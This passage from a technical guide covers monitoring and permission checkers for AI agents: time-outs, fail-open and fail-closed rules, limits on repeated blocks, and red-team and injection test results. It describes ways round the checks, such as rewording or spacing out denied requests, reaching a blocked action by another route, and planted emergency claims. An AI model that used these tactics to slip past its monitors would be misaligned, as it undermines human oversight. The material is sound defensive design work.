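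The formula assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that reviewers take questions in order. Real queues, however, have busy periods. If 60 questions arrived in one hour, the workload would be 4.0, and four reviewers would have no spare capacity to clear a backlog. The daily total could also reach 880 questions, the top of the range estimated earlier, in which case the company would need at least eight reviewers.

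Even with four reviewers, each would answer 75 questions a day. Anthropic's testers became much less attentive after 50 prompts, but they were answering them in the middle of other work. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each question may stay alert for longer. A company can measure reviewers' attention by occasionally planting a request they should refuse, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The paper also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage careful review.

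### What the agent may do while it waits

While an agent waits for an answer, it can safely read data, work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, and prepare changes that are easy to discard. Stopping completely for every question wastes time, but carrying on as if the answer were yes can make the question pointless. In the example with Alex's jobs, the agent could find out why the nine jobs failed. It shouldn't start replacements that need the space the cancelled jobs would free, or look for another way to cancel them.

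The agent can also save up non-urgent questions and ask them together, as long as the person answers each one separately. Someone who approves ten requests with a single button can easily miss a dangerous one.

The agent has to wait for approval in the background. AWS warns that its service for running agents ends a session after 15 minutes if a blocked agent stops responding to status checks. With three reviewers, more than one question in ten would wait that long. The AWS toolkit lets an agent report that it is busy while an approval is pending. If a job has restarted or changed owner by the time the approval arrives, the system should ask again. If nobody answers, the system has to follow a rule written in advance.

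### When repeated blocks should stop the agent

An agent that keeps getting blocked may have misunderstood the task or be following an attacker's instructions. This is why the tools have the limits mentioned earlier: three blocks in a row or 20 in a session for Claude Code, and three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews for Codex.

A limit on consecutive blocks catches an agent that repeats or rewords the same request. It's easy to avoid, though, because in Codex any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count. Codex's limit of ten denials in 50 reviews catches an agent that mixes harmless requests with forbidden ones, but only if at least a fifth of its requests are denied. An agent denied on every sixth request would never reach either limit. Under Claude Code's cap on the session total, the same agent would have to stop after 120 checks. A session cap catches an agent that keeps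 making forbidden requests at a low rate, but it also eventually interrupts very long sessions that have only had false blocks. A designer can use all three limits, since counting takes no noticeable time.

OpenAI doesn't count a time-out as a denial and tells the agent that a time-out alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. This is sensible because an overloaded checker could otherwise stop harmless agents.

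It makes more sense to weigh blocks by how serious the attempted action was than to count them equally. Three blocked attempts to install a package may only mean that the list of approved sites is too short, while one attempt to send passwords to an unknown address justifies stopping the agent immediately. Blocked attempts at the same result should also count together. If the checker refuses to let an agent delete a branch by command, and the agent then tries a web request and a script, those count as three attempts at the same deletion, even if the agent made harmless requests in between.

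When a limit stops the agent, the person who takes over needs to see what it was trying to do, what the checker blocked and why. Claude Code then returns to manual approval. This is risky if the user sees only the next command, because people approve nearly all such prompts. It would be better to ask the user whether the task should continue and, if so, with what scope.

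## What happens when no answer arrives in time

A check can end without a verdict because the checker is slow, overloaded or unreachable, or because its answer makes no sense. The system fails open if it then allows the action, and fails closed if it blocks it. Card networks do both, using stand-in rules that approve small payments and refuse large ones.

The system has options besides allowing or blocking the action. It can resend the check, which helps with a brief fault but makes the agent wait longer and adds load to the checker. It can use a simpler checker, such as a list of fixed rules on the same machine, which works without a network. Or it can leave the action undone while the agent continues with harmless work, such as reading files.

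Asking a person works only for a small number of actions. The company with a million agent actions a day sends its reviewer about 50 requests a minute. If the reviewer went down for half an hour, people would have to handle 1,500 requests, which would take them 100 hours at four minutes each.

In a two-stage check like auto mode's, the slow stage receives only actions that the fast stage has already flagged, so the fast stage can't replace the slow one when it doesn't answer in time.

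### What Copilot Studio does after one second

When Microsoft announced outside checkers for Copilot Studio in September 2025, it gave them one second to respond. If no answer came in that time, the agent "assumes approval and continues". Microsoft's later setup guide describes a setting for late answers and errors. The default is still to allow the action, but an administrator can change the setting to block it.

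A note in the same guide and Microsoft's page for developers who build checkers still describe only the old behaviour. But CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the security company's guide to connecting its own checker, confirms that Copilot Studio follows the administrator's setting. Copilot Studio therefore fails open unless someone has changed that setting.

In an example on Microsoft's developer page, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address. The checker's sample reply blocks the email because of that address. If the reply took 1.1 seconds, the default setting would already have let the email go.

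A checker that is always a little too slow would be worse than one that sometimes fails. At the default setting, the *SAFETY SENTRY* model's 1.57-second delay would let most actions run unchecked. The connection test at setup might not reveal the problem, because it sends an empty request with nothing to judge.

Microsoft's default of failing open, which lets the action run, can be defended. The outside checker adds to protections that Copilot Studio already has, and if the system failed closed, one faulty service could stop every agent in a company. Blocking an action also ends the agent's work on the whole request. Failing open is reasonable for an agent that answers questions from public documents, but not for one that sends email or changes customer records. Administrators configure the checker for each environment (a separately managed group of agents and data), so a company can put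 its riskier agents in an environment that blocks actions when no answer arrives.

### What Claude Code does without a verdict

Claude Code fails closed, meaning that an action doesn't run if the classifier is overloaded, times out or can't be reached. Claude receives a message, which includes the cause if Claude Code can identify it. According to Anthropic, Claude usually tries again on its own after a few seconds. Anthropic's *Error reference* explains that reads, searches and edits inside the project folder keep working because they don't go to the classifier.

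Some failures need a different response, because trying again won't help:

- If the session's transcript is too long for the classifier, Claude Code tries to shorten it. If that fails and a user is present, it asks the user to approve the action. With no user present, the action normally doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.
- A separate safety filter sometimes refuses to process the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then blocks the action, explains to Claude that nobody has judged it unsafe, and directs Claude to other tasks.
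- On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that provides access to AI models, a customer's account may lack permission to use the classifier's model. Every check then fails until somebody changes the account's permissions.

When a transcript is too long for auto mode to check an action, asking the user instead probably lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, and they did worst late in a session, when the transcript is most likely to be too long.

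Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that shortening the transcript can remove limits the user stated in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces these limits only while they remain in the transcript, because it rereads them from there at every check. A user who needs a firm limit can write it as a permanent block rule, which doesn't depend on the transcript or the classifier.

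### What Codex tells the agent

Codex also fails closed. OpenAI's description of the reviewer's first version, *Add guardian approval MVP*, lists time-outs, failures to start, malformed answers and any other review error as reasons to block the action. But OpenAI explains that Codex doesn't report a time-out to the agent as a denial.

An agent that mistakes a time-out for proof that its action was unsafe might abandon a good command and waste time on a worse one.

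The distinction also helps people find the fault. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, describes a March 2026 problem in which an error in a response from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, left a Codex review without a verdict, so Codex blocked the request. Rewriting the safety policy would not have helped, because the policy had not caused the failure. Vaughan suggests watching for blocked requests with no assessment attached, since they are an early sign of an unreliable checker.

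### Comparing the cost of allowing and blocking

Comparing expected losses, which helped to set the thresholds of a two-stage check, can also replace a general preference for failing open or closed. Let p again be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and C the cost of blocking. Allowing the action costs p × L on average. Blocking costs about C, because almost all blocked actions would have been harmless. The system should therefore allow an action without a verdict only if

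p × L < C.

L depends on how much of the damage can be repaired. If an agent deletes a database worth $200,000 and the company has a tested backup that takes $2,000 of work to restore, L is about $2,000. Without a backup, L is the full $200,000.

C includes the time lost by the agent and by anyone waiting for the result. It can be close to zero if the check will probably succeed a minute later. C also includes the risk that repeated blocks will lead people to turn checks off, as Trębacz and colleagues found with Codex. That risk is hard to quantify.

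Suppose blocking an action costs $5 and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Under this rule, the system could allow any action with an unrecoverable loss below $50,000. That limit is far too high, because one in 10,000 is the rate of harm for all actions, and the rule should use the rate for actions whose checks timed out.

### A time-out is evidence of harm

Harmful actions may take longer to check, because they are more likely to raise doubts that the checker has to resolve. Suppose checks time out on 1% of harmless actions and 50% of harmful ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless:

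| | Total | Checks that time out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All actions | 1,000,000 | 10,049 |

Of the 10,049 actions without a verdict, 50 are harmful, or about one in 200. The time-out has raised p, the probability that an action is harmful, by a factor of 50. If blocking costs $5, the system should allow an action without a verdict only if the unrecoverable loss would be below about $1,000.

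For rare harms, p rises by roughly the ratio of the time-out rate for harmful actions to the rate for harmless ones. The 50% in this example is an assumption, but such a gap could arise in auto mode. According to its published figures, the fast stage flagged about 93% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test and 8.5% of ordinary ones, and only flagged actions go on to the slow stage. Even if the slow stage timed out equally often on both kinds, a harmful action would be about 11 times as likely as a harmless one to end in a time-out. That would raise p from one in 10,000 to about one in 900.

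An attacker could raise p further by deliberately slowing the check, for example by hiding a harmful command in a very long script. Attackers have a reason to try this if the system fails open, because an action then runs when its check times out. If every harmful action timed out, p would be about one in 100.

During a general outage, however, harmful and harmless actions time out equally often, so p stays at one in 10,000. The software should therefore look at whether other agents are getting answers. An action that times out while hundreds of other checks succeed is more suspicious than one that times out along with all the rest. But an attacker who can overload the checker could imitate a general outage, so the operator can safely use the lower figure only if they know what caused the outage.

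Designers can estimate whether actions that time out are riskier than others by letting late checks finish and recording the verdicts. If the checker would have blocked one in 50 late actions but blocks only one in 1,000 of those it judges on time, a time-out is a strong warning sign. The checker can make mistakes, so a person should review a sample of its verdicts.

### When blocking does more harm

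Some actions prevent damage, and delaying them can be worse than running them unchecked. Suppose an operations agent finds that an access key has leaked and asks to disable it. The leak costs the company an expected $200 a minute, and the checker will be down for ten minutes, so C is $2,000. Disabling the wrong key would interrupt a service and cost $20,000. With p at one in 200, allowing the action costs $100 on average, so the system should allow it. Even with p at one in 20, the average cost would be $1,000, which is still less than C.

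The same argument can apply to restarting a crashed service, rolling back a faulty release, or pausing an account that shows signs of fraud. People can undo all of these fairly easily, which keeps L low. An emergency rule should use the reversible version of an action where possible, such as disabling a key instead of deleting it.

Blocking can also do harm in the middle of a job. An agent that replaces a server might stop the old one and then start the new one. If the checker fails between the two steps, blocking the second leaves customers with no server. It is safer to check both steps together before the first one runs, or to approve in advance the command that restarts the old server.

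An agent that repairs servers may need to fix the fault that stopped the checker. If restarting the checker requires the checker's approval, the agent can't restart it. The company needs a fixed rule for that one command, or a person who can run it.

An attacker can exploit exceptions like these by planting text that claims there is an emergency. The designer should therefore list the emergency actions and their exact targets in advance. Monitoring software should confirm that the service is down, because the agent may be repeating a false claim it has read.

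### Stand-in rules and exposure limits

The table below gives stand-in rules for the operations agent whose tiers appeared earlier. The rules apply once the time limit has passed and any retry has failed. Each rule has an exposure limit, which caps how much the agents can do under it. The numbers are examples.

| Action | Stand-in rule | Limit per agent per day | Limit for all agents per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
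| Reading logs, code and dashboards | Continue; block confidential data and credentials | None | None |
| Editing project files | Continue; block files that a running system reads | None | None |
| Running shell commands | Run only in a sandbox that holds copies, and keep the results there until a check | None | None |
| Sending messages outside the company | Hold until the checker returns | 0 | 0 |
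| Restarting a service | Allow if monitoring shows that it is down | 1 | 10 |
| Deleting data, backups or logs, or granting access | Block until a person approves | 0 | 0 |
| Making payments | Allow up to $50 to a known supplier if the bill is due today; hold the rest | 5 payments | $10,000 |

If no answer arrives in time, the system should make a payment only when waiting would cost more than the expected loss from paying unchecked. An unchecked $50 payment with a one in 200 chance of losing the full amount loses 25 cents on average, so paying makes sense if a late payment would incur a $10 fee. If the bill isn't due until next week, waiting costs nothing, so the system should hold the payment.

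The last column matters because one outage can affect every agent at once. If each agent can make five $50 payments without review, it can pay out at most $250. A company with 1,000 such agents and no shared limit could pay out $250,000 before anyone reviewed a payment.

The average loss would be much lower. At an error rate of one in 200, 25 of the 5,000 payments would be wrong, for a loss of $1,250. However, the actual loss could be much larger than this average, because the errors may share a cause. The agents probably run on the same model and use the same supplier list. If an attacker had changed one supplier's bank details on the list, every payment to that supplier would go to the attacker. A shared limit of $10,000 would stop all the agents after 200 payments of $50.

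The limits should apply per day, not per outage. Otherwise, a checker that failed ten times in a day would give the agents ten fresh allowances, and the worst case without a shared limit would be $2.5 million. The software should also count actions by task or by user. If each agent had its own allowance, an agent could get around its limit by starting more agents.

If agents share a spending limit, they need a shared counter to track it, and that counter may fail in the same outage. The company can instead divide the limit among the agents beforehand, as a bank does when it stores offline limits on a chip card. Splitting $10,000 equally among 1,000 agents would give each one $10, too little for a $50 payment. It would be more useful to give $250 each to the 40 agents that pay urgent bills and nothing to the others.

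The table's exception for project files blocks a workaround that an outage could make more common. An agent that can't get a command checked might edit such a file instead, as the agent did in the tests by Ji and colleagues when it couldn't find the usual command. The time-out message should therefore tell the agent to wait or do other work, and not to seek the same result another way.

### Retries that prolong an overload

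Suppose a checker can answer 100 requests a second, in the order they arrive, and a brief network fault causes 1,000 agents to send a request at the same moment. If the time limit is five seconds, the first 500 agents get an answer. The other 500 give up and immediately resend their requests.

The checker still has the 500 old requests in its queue, so it spends the next five seconds answering requests that have already expired. By the time it reaches the retries, they have expired too, and the agents have sent a third set. This can continue indefinitely, even though the checker is running at full speed and no new work has arrived.

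The simplest remedy is to attach an expiry time to each request so that the checker can discard expired ones. Waiting before a retry also works. If the 500 agents paused for five seconds, the checker would clear the old requests first and then answer all the new ones in time. The pause should include a random amount, so that the agents don't all return at once, and it should grow after each failure. OpenClaw does this for one kind of background request. After two failures in a row it waits five seconds, and the delay then doubles with each further failure, up to 60 seconds.

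When more than one layer retries, the number of attempts multiplies. Claude Code resends many failed requests to its main model up to ten times, for a total of 11 attempts. If the software that calls a checker did the same, and the agent proposed the blocked action three times, that action could cause 33 checks. Only one layer should retry, and it should track the time remaining before the outer limit expires.

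Some of Claude Code's checks now run on Anthropic's servers. When a server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, sometimes after a pause to delay Claude's next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn. Earlier versions blocked each action immediately and didn't stop the turn, so an agent could keep trying throughout an outage.

Some failures recur on every retry until their cause is fixed. In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login made every classifier request fail, so auto mode blocked every action it was supposed to check until the login was renewed. Claude Code now renews the login itself and retries once.

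If many checks in a row have failed, the system can stop sending them and apply the stand-in rules immediately, sending only an occasional test request to see whether the checker is back. Mastercard's network does something similar when a bank's processor is already known to be offline. Skipping the checks saves agents a full wait before each action, which with a nine-second limit would add up to 15 minutes over 100 actions that need a check.

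A system can safely repeat a check, but often not the action itself. If the connection to the model breaks after Claude has finished writing a tool call, Claude Code doesn't send the request again, because the same call could then run twice. Instead, it runs the call it already has and continues from the result. A system that loses contact during a payment should likewise find out whether the payment went through before trying again.

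### Reviewing what ran and returning to normal

Once the checker is back, it should review every action the stand-in rules allowed. Suppose the half-hour outage affected 1,500 requests, of which the rules allowed 300 and blocked or held 1,200. If the checker can handle 75 requests a minute and normal work takes up 50, it has room for 25 more. Reviewing the 300 allowed actions would take 12 minutes, and reviewing the other 1,200 would take another 48 if the agents still needed them.

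The reviewer should start with actions that somebody can still stop, such as a deletion in Railway's waiting period or a payment that the bank hasn't yet sent. It should then review actions that may still be causing damage, such as a change to a live service. The reviewer can also see what each action did, which the original checker couldn't.

The review needs a log that records the exact action, the stand-in rule that decided it, and the reason there was no verdict. A tool call isn't enough to identify each check. Vaughan explains that one shell command in Codex can trigger several reviews, while a review of a network connection may have no tool call attached, so Codex gives every review its own number. Copilot Studio logs every exchange with an outside checker, and an administrator who uses the default setting can check that log for actions that ran without an answer.

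The review should also cover blocked actions, because an important job may have gone undone. Claude Code's list of recently denied actions doesn't show all of them. According to Anthropic, it leaves out actions that Claude Code blocked because the classifier's answer was unreadable or a separate safety filter refused the request.

Agents may already have built on the results of unchecked actions. Claude Code has a similar problem when one agent finishes work for another and a safety filter prevents the final review. It passes on the results with a warning that nobody has reviewed them and that the receiving agent should treat them as untrusted. Results from stand-in actions could carry the same warning until the checker approves them.

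If a review finds that an action caused harm, the operator should pause the agent and examine what it has done since the action. The same stand-in rule may have allowed similar actions by other agents, so the operator should also search the log for those.

Normal checking should resume in stages. If all the waiting agents submitted their held actions at once, they could overload the checker again. The system might wait until 20 test checks in a row have finished on time, then let a tenth of the agents resume, and add the rest over several minutes. A single successful check is not enough evidence of recovery, because an overloaded checker may answer one request and fail on the next ten.

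Held actions shouldn't run automatically when the checker becomes available again, because circumstances may have changed. For example, a person may have already paid a bill that the agent was waiting to pay. The agent should check the current state and make a new request if it still needs the action, and the system should ignore any late verdict on the old request. Claude Code similarly discards a verdict if the user changes the permission mode during the check and the new mode wouldn't have required one.

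## Testing the system and watching it in use

A company should test its checkers and fallback rules before any agent depends on them. It makes sense to start with the cheapest test, so that a checker that can't recognise a harmful deletion fails before anyone spends a week measuring its speed:

1. Run the checker on actions that people have labelled as acceptable or harmful.
2. Attack it with inputs designed to mislead it.
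3. Measure its delay under heavy load.
4. Slow it down, break it and switch it off.
5. Run it on live actions, recording its verdicts without enforcing them.

### Accuracy on labelled actions

Logs contain many acceptable actions but few harmful ones. Anthropic's set of 52 harmful actions includes only those that somebody noticed, and a checker may do worse on ones that went unnoticed.

Auto mode missed nine of the 52, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. With 90 misses in 520 actions, the range would be 14% to 21%, which is only about a third as wide because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To have an 80% chance of telling a checker with a 17% miss rate from one with a 10% miss rate, a company would need about 370 harmful examples per checker, though fewer may be enough if both judge the same examples.

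Each harmful example should have a harmless partner that looks the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 scenarios that each put one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The request has valid permission in two contexts but not in the other two, for example because somebody has withdrawn it. A checker that treats every refund as risky gets half the contexts wrong. Three security specialists labelled the contexts separately and agreed on 186 of the 200, so a company should have at least two people label each action and settle their disagreements before the test.

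The results should count wrong verdicts separately from unusable ones. In one of the team's tests, a small model reviewed 80 permitted and 80 forbidden requests. None of the forbidden requests ran, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 because the model's answers didn't fit the required format, and only ten of the permitted requests ran. When software forced the answers into the right format, the system still blocked all the forbidden requests, and 71 of the permitted ones ran.

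A model that scores well on somebody else's test may not do as well elsewhere. One of the models, GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 requests correctly, but it was right on only 84% of 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, mainly because it refused valid requests.

Verdicts can also change between runs. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company should therefore run the test several times, but the repeats measure consistency and don't count as new examples.

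Anyone who later changes the checker should compare the old and new verdicts request by request, because totals can hide losses. When Jing and colleagues put Safeguard behind a stronger model as a second reviewer, it removed the one wrong approval but rejected 171 permitted requests. They recommend accepting a change only if the new version blocks the designated harmful actions, always returns a usable verdict, and still allows every request on a fixed list of permitted ones, regardless of gains elsewhere.

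### Attacks on the checker

An attacker searches for the cases a checker gets wrong, so accuracy on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that the checker will resist attack. Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. The team inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, and also used existing benchmarks and live tests (Apollo Research, *Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026).

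Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic used them to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. For example, if it had originally missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, it would now catch about 60 of those and miss about 18 that it had caught before, leaving about 78 misses.

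The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets combined. The result on the second set is better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to it. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were synthetic and deliberately hard, so 7% isn't the miss rate in normal use. It doesn't report how many attacks there were or whether the new version blocks acceptable actions more often.

A company can copy the method by holding back part of its own attack set until after the fixes. It also has to decide in advance what counts as stopping an attack. Apollo Research asks whether a checker should step in when an agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. A test that requires a block at the writing stage would count a checker that waits as having missed.

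### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to run the July 2026 injection test of Claude Code and Codex. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as leaking data or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Anthropic published.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a checker | With a checker |
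|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, three models together | 2 of 2,160 (0.09%) | 0 of 2,160 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 of 720 (19.03%) | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |

The Claude results contain almost no information about auto mode, because only two attacks succeeded without it. The Codex results give a better idea of what a checker can add. Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks by 69%, though Codex with auto-review still did worse than Claude Code without a checker.

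No successes in 720 attempts doesn't prove a success rate of zero. The formula behind Gao's count of safe examples also gives an upper bound p on the success rate, with 95% confidence, after n independent attempts without a success:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For 720 attempts this upper bound is 0.4%. But the ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs always ended the same way, there would really be only 72 tests, and the bound would be 4%.

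The truth lies between these extremes. Let k be the number of scenarios, m the number of runs of each, and r the correlation between runs, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The effective number of tests is

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With r at 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, so the bound is 2.3%. The true rate for Codex could be 4% to 8% if all the runs were independent, or 2% to 14% if only the scenarios were independent.

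The comparison between the two products has other limits. The testers optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than against auto mode or any model in the test. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and that version might do better.

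Above all, the bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, called Anthropic's claims big and was not ready to accept them. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Both results can be true, because a new kind of attack can succeed where 72 older ones failed. A test plan should therefore include both a fixed set of attacks to measure progress and people who try to invent new ones.

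### Heavy load and broken checkers

The company with 1,000 agents sends its reviewer 50 requests a minute on average, so the load test should reach several times that rate, with session records as long as real ones. The test software should send requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier answers have arrived, so that it measures the delays real agents would face. Suppose the checker freezes for one minute of a ten-minute test. Software that waits for each answer before sending the next request records only one slow check, and the 95th percentile looks normal. On a fixed schedule of 50 requests a minute, 50 of the 500 requests arrive during the freeze and wait 30 seconds on average, which puts the 95th percentile at about 30 seconds.

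Next, the company should cause the failures that its stand-in rules are meant to handle. It can do this in a copy of the system with dummy accounts:

| Fault to cause | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Every verdict arrives one second after the time limit | Stand-in rules decide, late verdicts change nothing, and an operator gets an alert |
| The checker is unreachable for 30 minutes | Unchecked payments stop at the shared $10,000 limit, and deletions wait for a person |
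| The checker returns nonsense | The system treats it as no answer and logs the reason |
| The shared spending counter fails too | Only agents with their own prepaid allowance can make payments |
| The connection breaks just after a payment | The agent finds out whether the payment went through and doesn't send it twice |
| The checker returns while 1,000 agents are waiting | Agents resume in stages and the delay stays within the limit |

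During each failure, the testers should also watch for agents switching to routes that no checker covers, because a list of timed-out checks wouldn't show this.

### A trial without enforcement

In the last test, the checker judges live actions but its verdicts have no effect. The company has to keep its existing protection, usually manual approval, because the checker isn't blocking anything yet. Measuring false blocks this way takes little work, since people only have to review the actions the checker would have blocked. At auto mode's March 2026 rate of 0.4%, the 72,000 requests a day would produce about 288 false blocks.

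Such a trial can't show how agents respond to a block or how users respond to the delay. The rest of a session is also unrealistic after an action the checker would have blocked, because a real block would have changed what the agent did next. The company should therefore follow the trial by enforcing the checker's verdicts for a small, randomly chosen share of agents, such as 5%.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions illustrates why the random choice matters. The rates of serious unrequested harm in that comparison were 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and Anthropic reports a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

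But users chose their own mode, and some, like the Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article, approve actions by hand because their work is riskier.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag those 63 and 937 harmless sessions with manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions involve serious harm. If they flag all 63 in auto mode too, but also 2,562 harmless sessions, perhaps because those sessions run longer, the share is 2.4%, even though auto mode has prevented no harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode. Its comparison is useful because it covers real work, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

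A randomised trial would settle the question, but it would have to be large. If one session in 100 is flagged and the true rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, a company would need about 45,000 sessions in each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 agents each running five sessions a day, the trial would take 18 days.

### What to record in use

Once the checker is enforcing its verdicts, the company should record:

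- the median, 95th and 99th percentile delay for each tier
- checks that time out or return no usable verdict
- actions that ran on stand-in rules
- blocks that a user overrode
- blocks per session
- users who switch checks off or write broad allow rules

Trębacz and colleagues also track how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox and which commands the reviewer sees most. If too many of these commands are routine, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

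Commercial products already log much of this. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that Claude Code can export every permission decision with its source, every change of permission mode, and the running time of hooks. The source "config" covers allow rules, the permission mode and tools that are always safe, but the log doesn't show which one applied. "Config" also covers failed permission prompts, which Claude Code recorded as user refusals before version 2.1.216, so upgrading could lower the recorded number of refusals even if users behaved the same way. The log omits the text of commands unless an administrator chooses to include it.

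The direction of a mode change matters, because a user who switches from auto mode to manual approval before working on a live system is being careful, while one who switches to bypassing all checks has probably lost patience with them.

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to look at first |
|---|---|---|
| Steady median delay but a rising 95th percentile | More actions reach the slow stage, or it is overloaded | Share of actions the fast stage flags |
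| Time-outs for all agents at once | An outage or overload | The checker's servers and network |
| Time-outs for one agent while others get answers | Very long input, or an attempt to slow the check | The actions that timed out |
| More stand-in approvals on ordinary days | The time limit is too short | The 99th percentile delay |
| Many blocks in one project, mostly overridden | False blocks | The list of trusted locations and the scope statement |
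| Many blocks in one session, on unrelated targets | A confused agent or planted instructions | The session, after pausing it |
| Hardly any blocks | The system is failing open, or a new allow rule skips the checker | Recent changes to settings |
| More users bypassing checks | Slow checks or false blocks | Those users' last sessions before the switch |

A sudden lack of blocks is the easiest of these to overlook, because no user complains about it. To catch it, the company can send the checker a few known harmful requests each day, aimed at dummy targets. If the checker normally misses 10% of such requests, and its misses are independent, it has a one in 100,000 chance of allowing five in a row, so five straight approvals would almost certainly mean that something had broken.

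### Finding the misses among allowed actions

Blocks are easy to review because there are few of them, but misses are hidden among the 71,300 actions that the company's reviewer approves each day. Sampling heavily from the doubtful approvals, such as actions that the fast stage flagged and the slow stage cleared, is more efficient than a purely random sample, which would consist mostly of obviously harmless actions. The company can then estimate the total number of misses by scaling up the results from each group separately.

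Suppose that 1,300 of each day's approvals are doubtful and 70,000 are not, and that people review 300 from each group every day for 30 days:

| | Doubtful approvals | Other approvals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total in 30 days | 39,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Reviewed | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Found harmful | 180 (2%) | 0 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 780 | 0, but possibly up to 700 |

The 700 comes from the 3/n rule (3/9,000 × 2.1 million). To calculate the miss rate, the company also needs the number of harmful actions it blocked. If a sample shows that 80% of the month's 21,000 blocks were justified, that number is 16,800. The estimated miss rate is then 780 / (780 + 16,800), or 4.4%. If the other approvals did include 700 harmful actions, the rate would be 8.1%.

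These reviews don't delay any agent, but 600 a day at two minutes each take 20 hours of work. A slow, capable model with no time limit could read far more actions, and people could then check the ones it flags as doubtful and a random sample of the rest. The 928,000 actions a day that run inside the sandbox need a separate sample because no checker reviews them.

### Acceptance criteria for the company's system

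The company should write down its pass marks before it runs the tests, so that nobody lowers them to fit the results. The marks below suit the operations agent and the queue from the earlier examples. They are a starting point, and a company with more to lose should tighten them.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| The checker stops harmful actions | At most 20 misses in 300 varied examples | Shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% |
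| It resists attacks | No irreversible harm in 300 different scenarios | Puts the success rate of similar attacks below 1% |
| Deleting data always waits for a person | No exceptions in any test | A fixed rule enforces this, so one failure is a bug |
| Permitted work continues | Every request on a fixed list runs | The list holds jobs the company can't do without |
| False blocks are rare | At most 0.2% of acceptable requests | With 72 checks a day, about one agent in seven has a false block on a given day |
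| Checks finish in time | 99% within nine seconds at twice the busiest load | Nine seconds is what the outer time limit leaves for the check |
| Stand-in rules hold | Every drill ends as planned | Total unchecked payments stay within $10,000 a day |
| People answer well and promptly | 95% of questions picked up within five minutes; at least 90% of planted harmful requests refused | Four reviewers can manage the wait, but only planted requests test their attention |
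| Users leave the checks on | At most 2% of sessions bypass them | Bypassing at this rate raises a 10% miss rate to about 12% |

The first mark is hard to meet. Auto mode's 17% and Auto-review's 9.7% on overeager actions would both fail it, although the company's own examples may be easier or harder than the ones used to test those systems. A checker that fails can still be useful if it has less to decide. The company could limit it to commands that can be undone and send outgoing messages and restarts to human reviewers, but it would need to hire more of them. It could also require a scope statement for every task and repeat the test, since missing rules caused most of the misses Yang and colleagues found.
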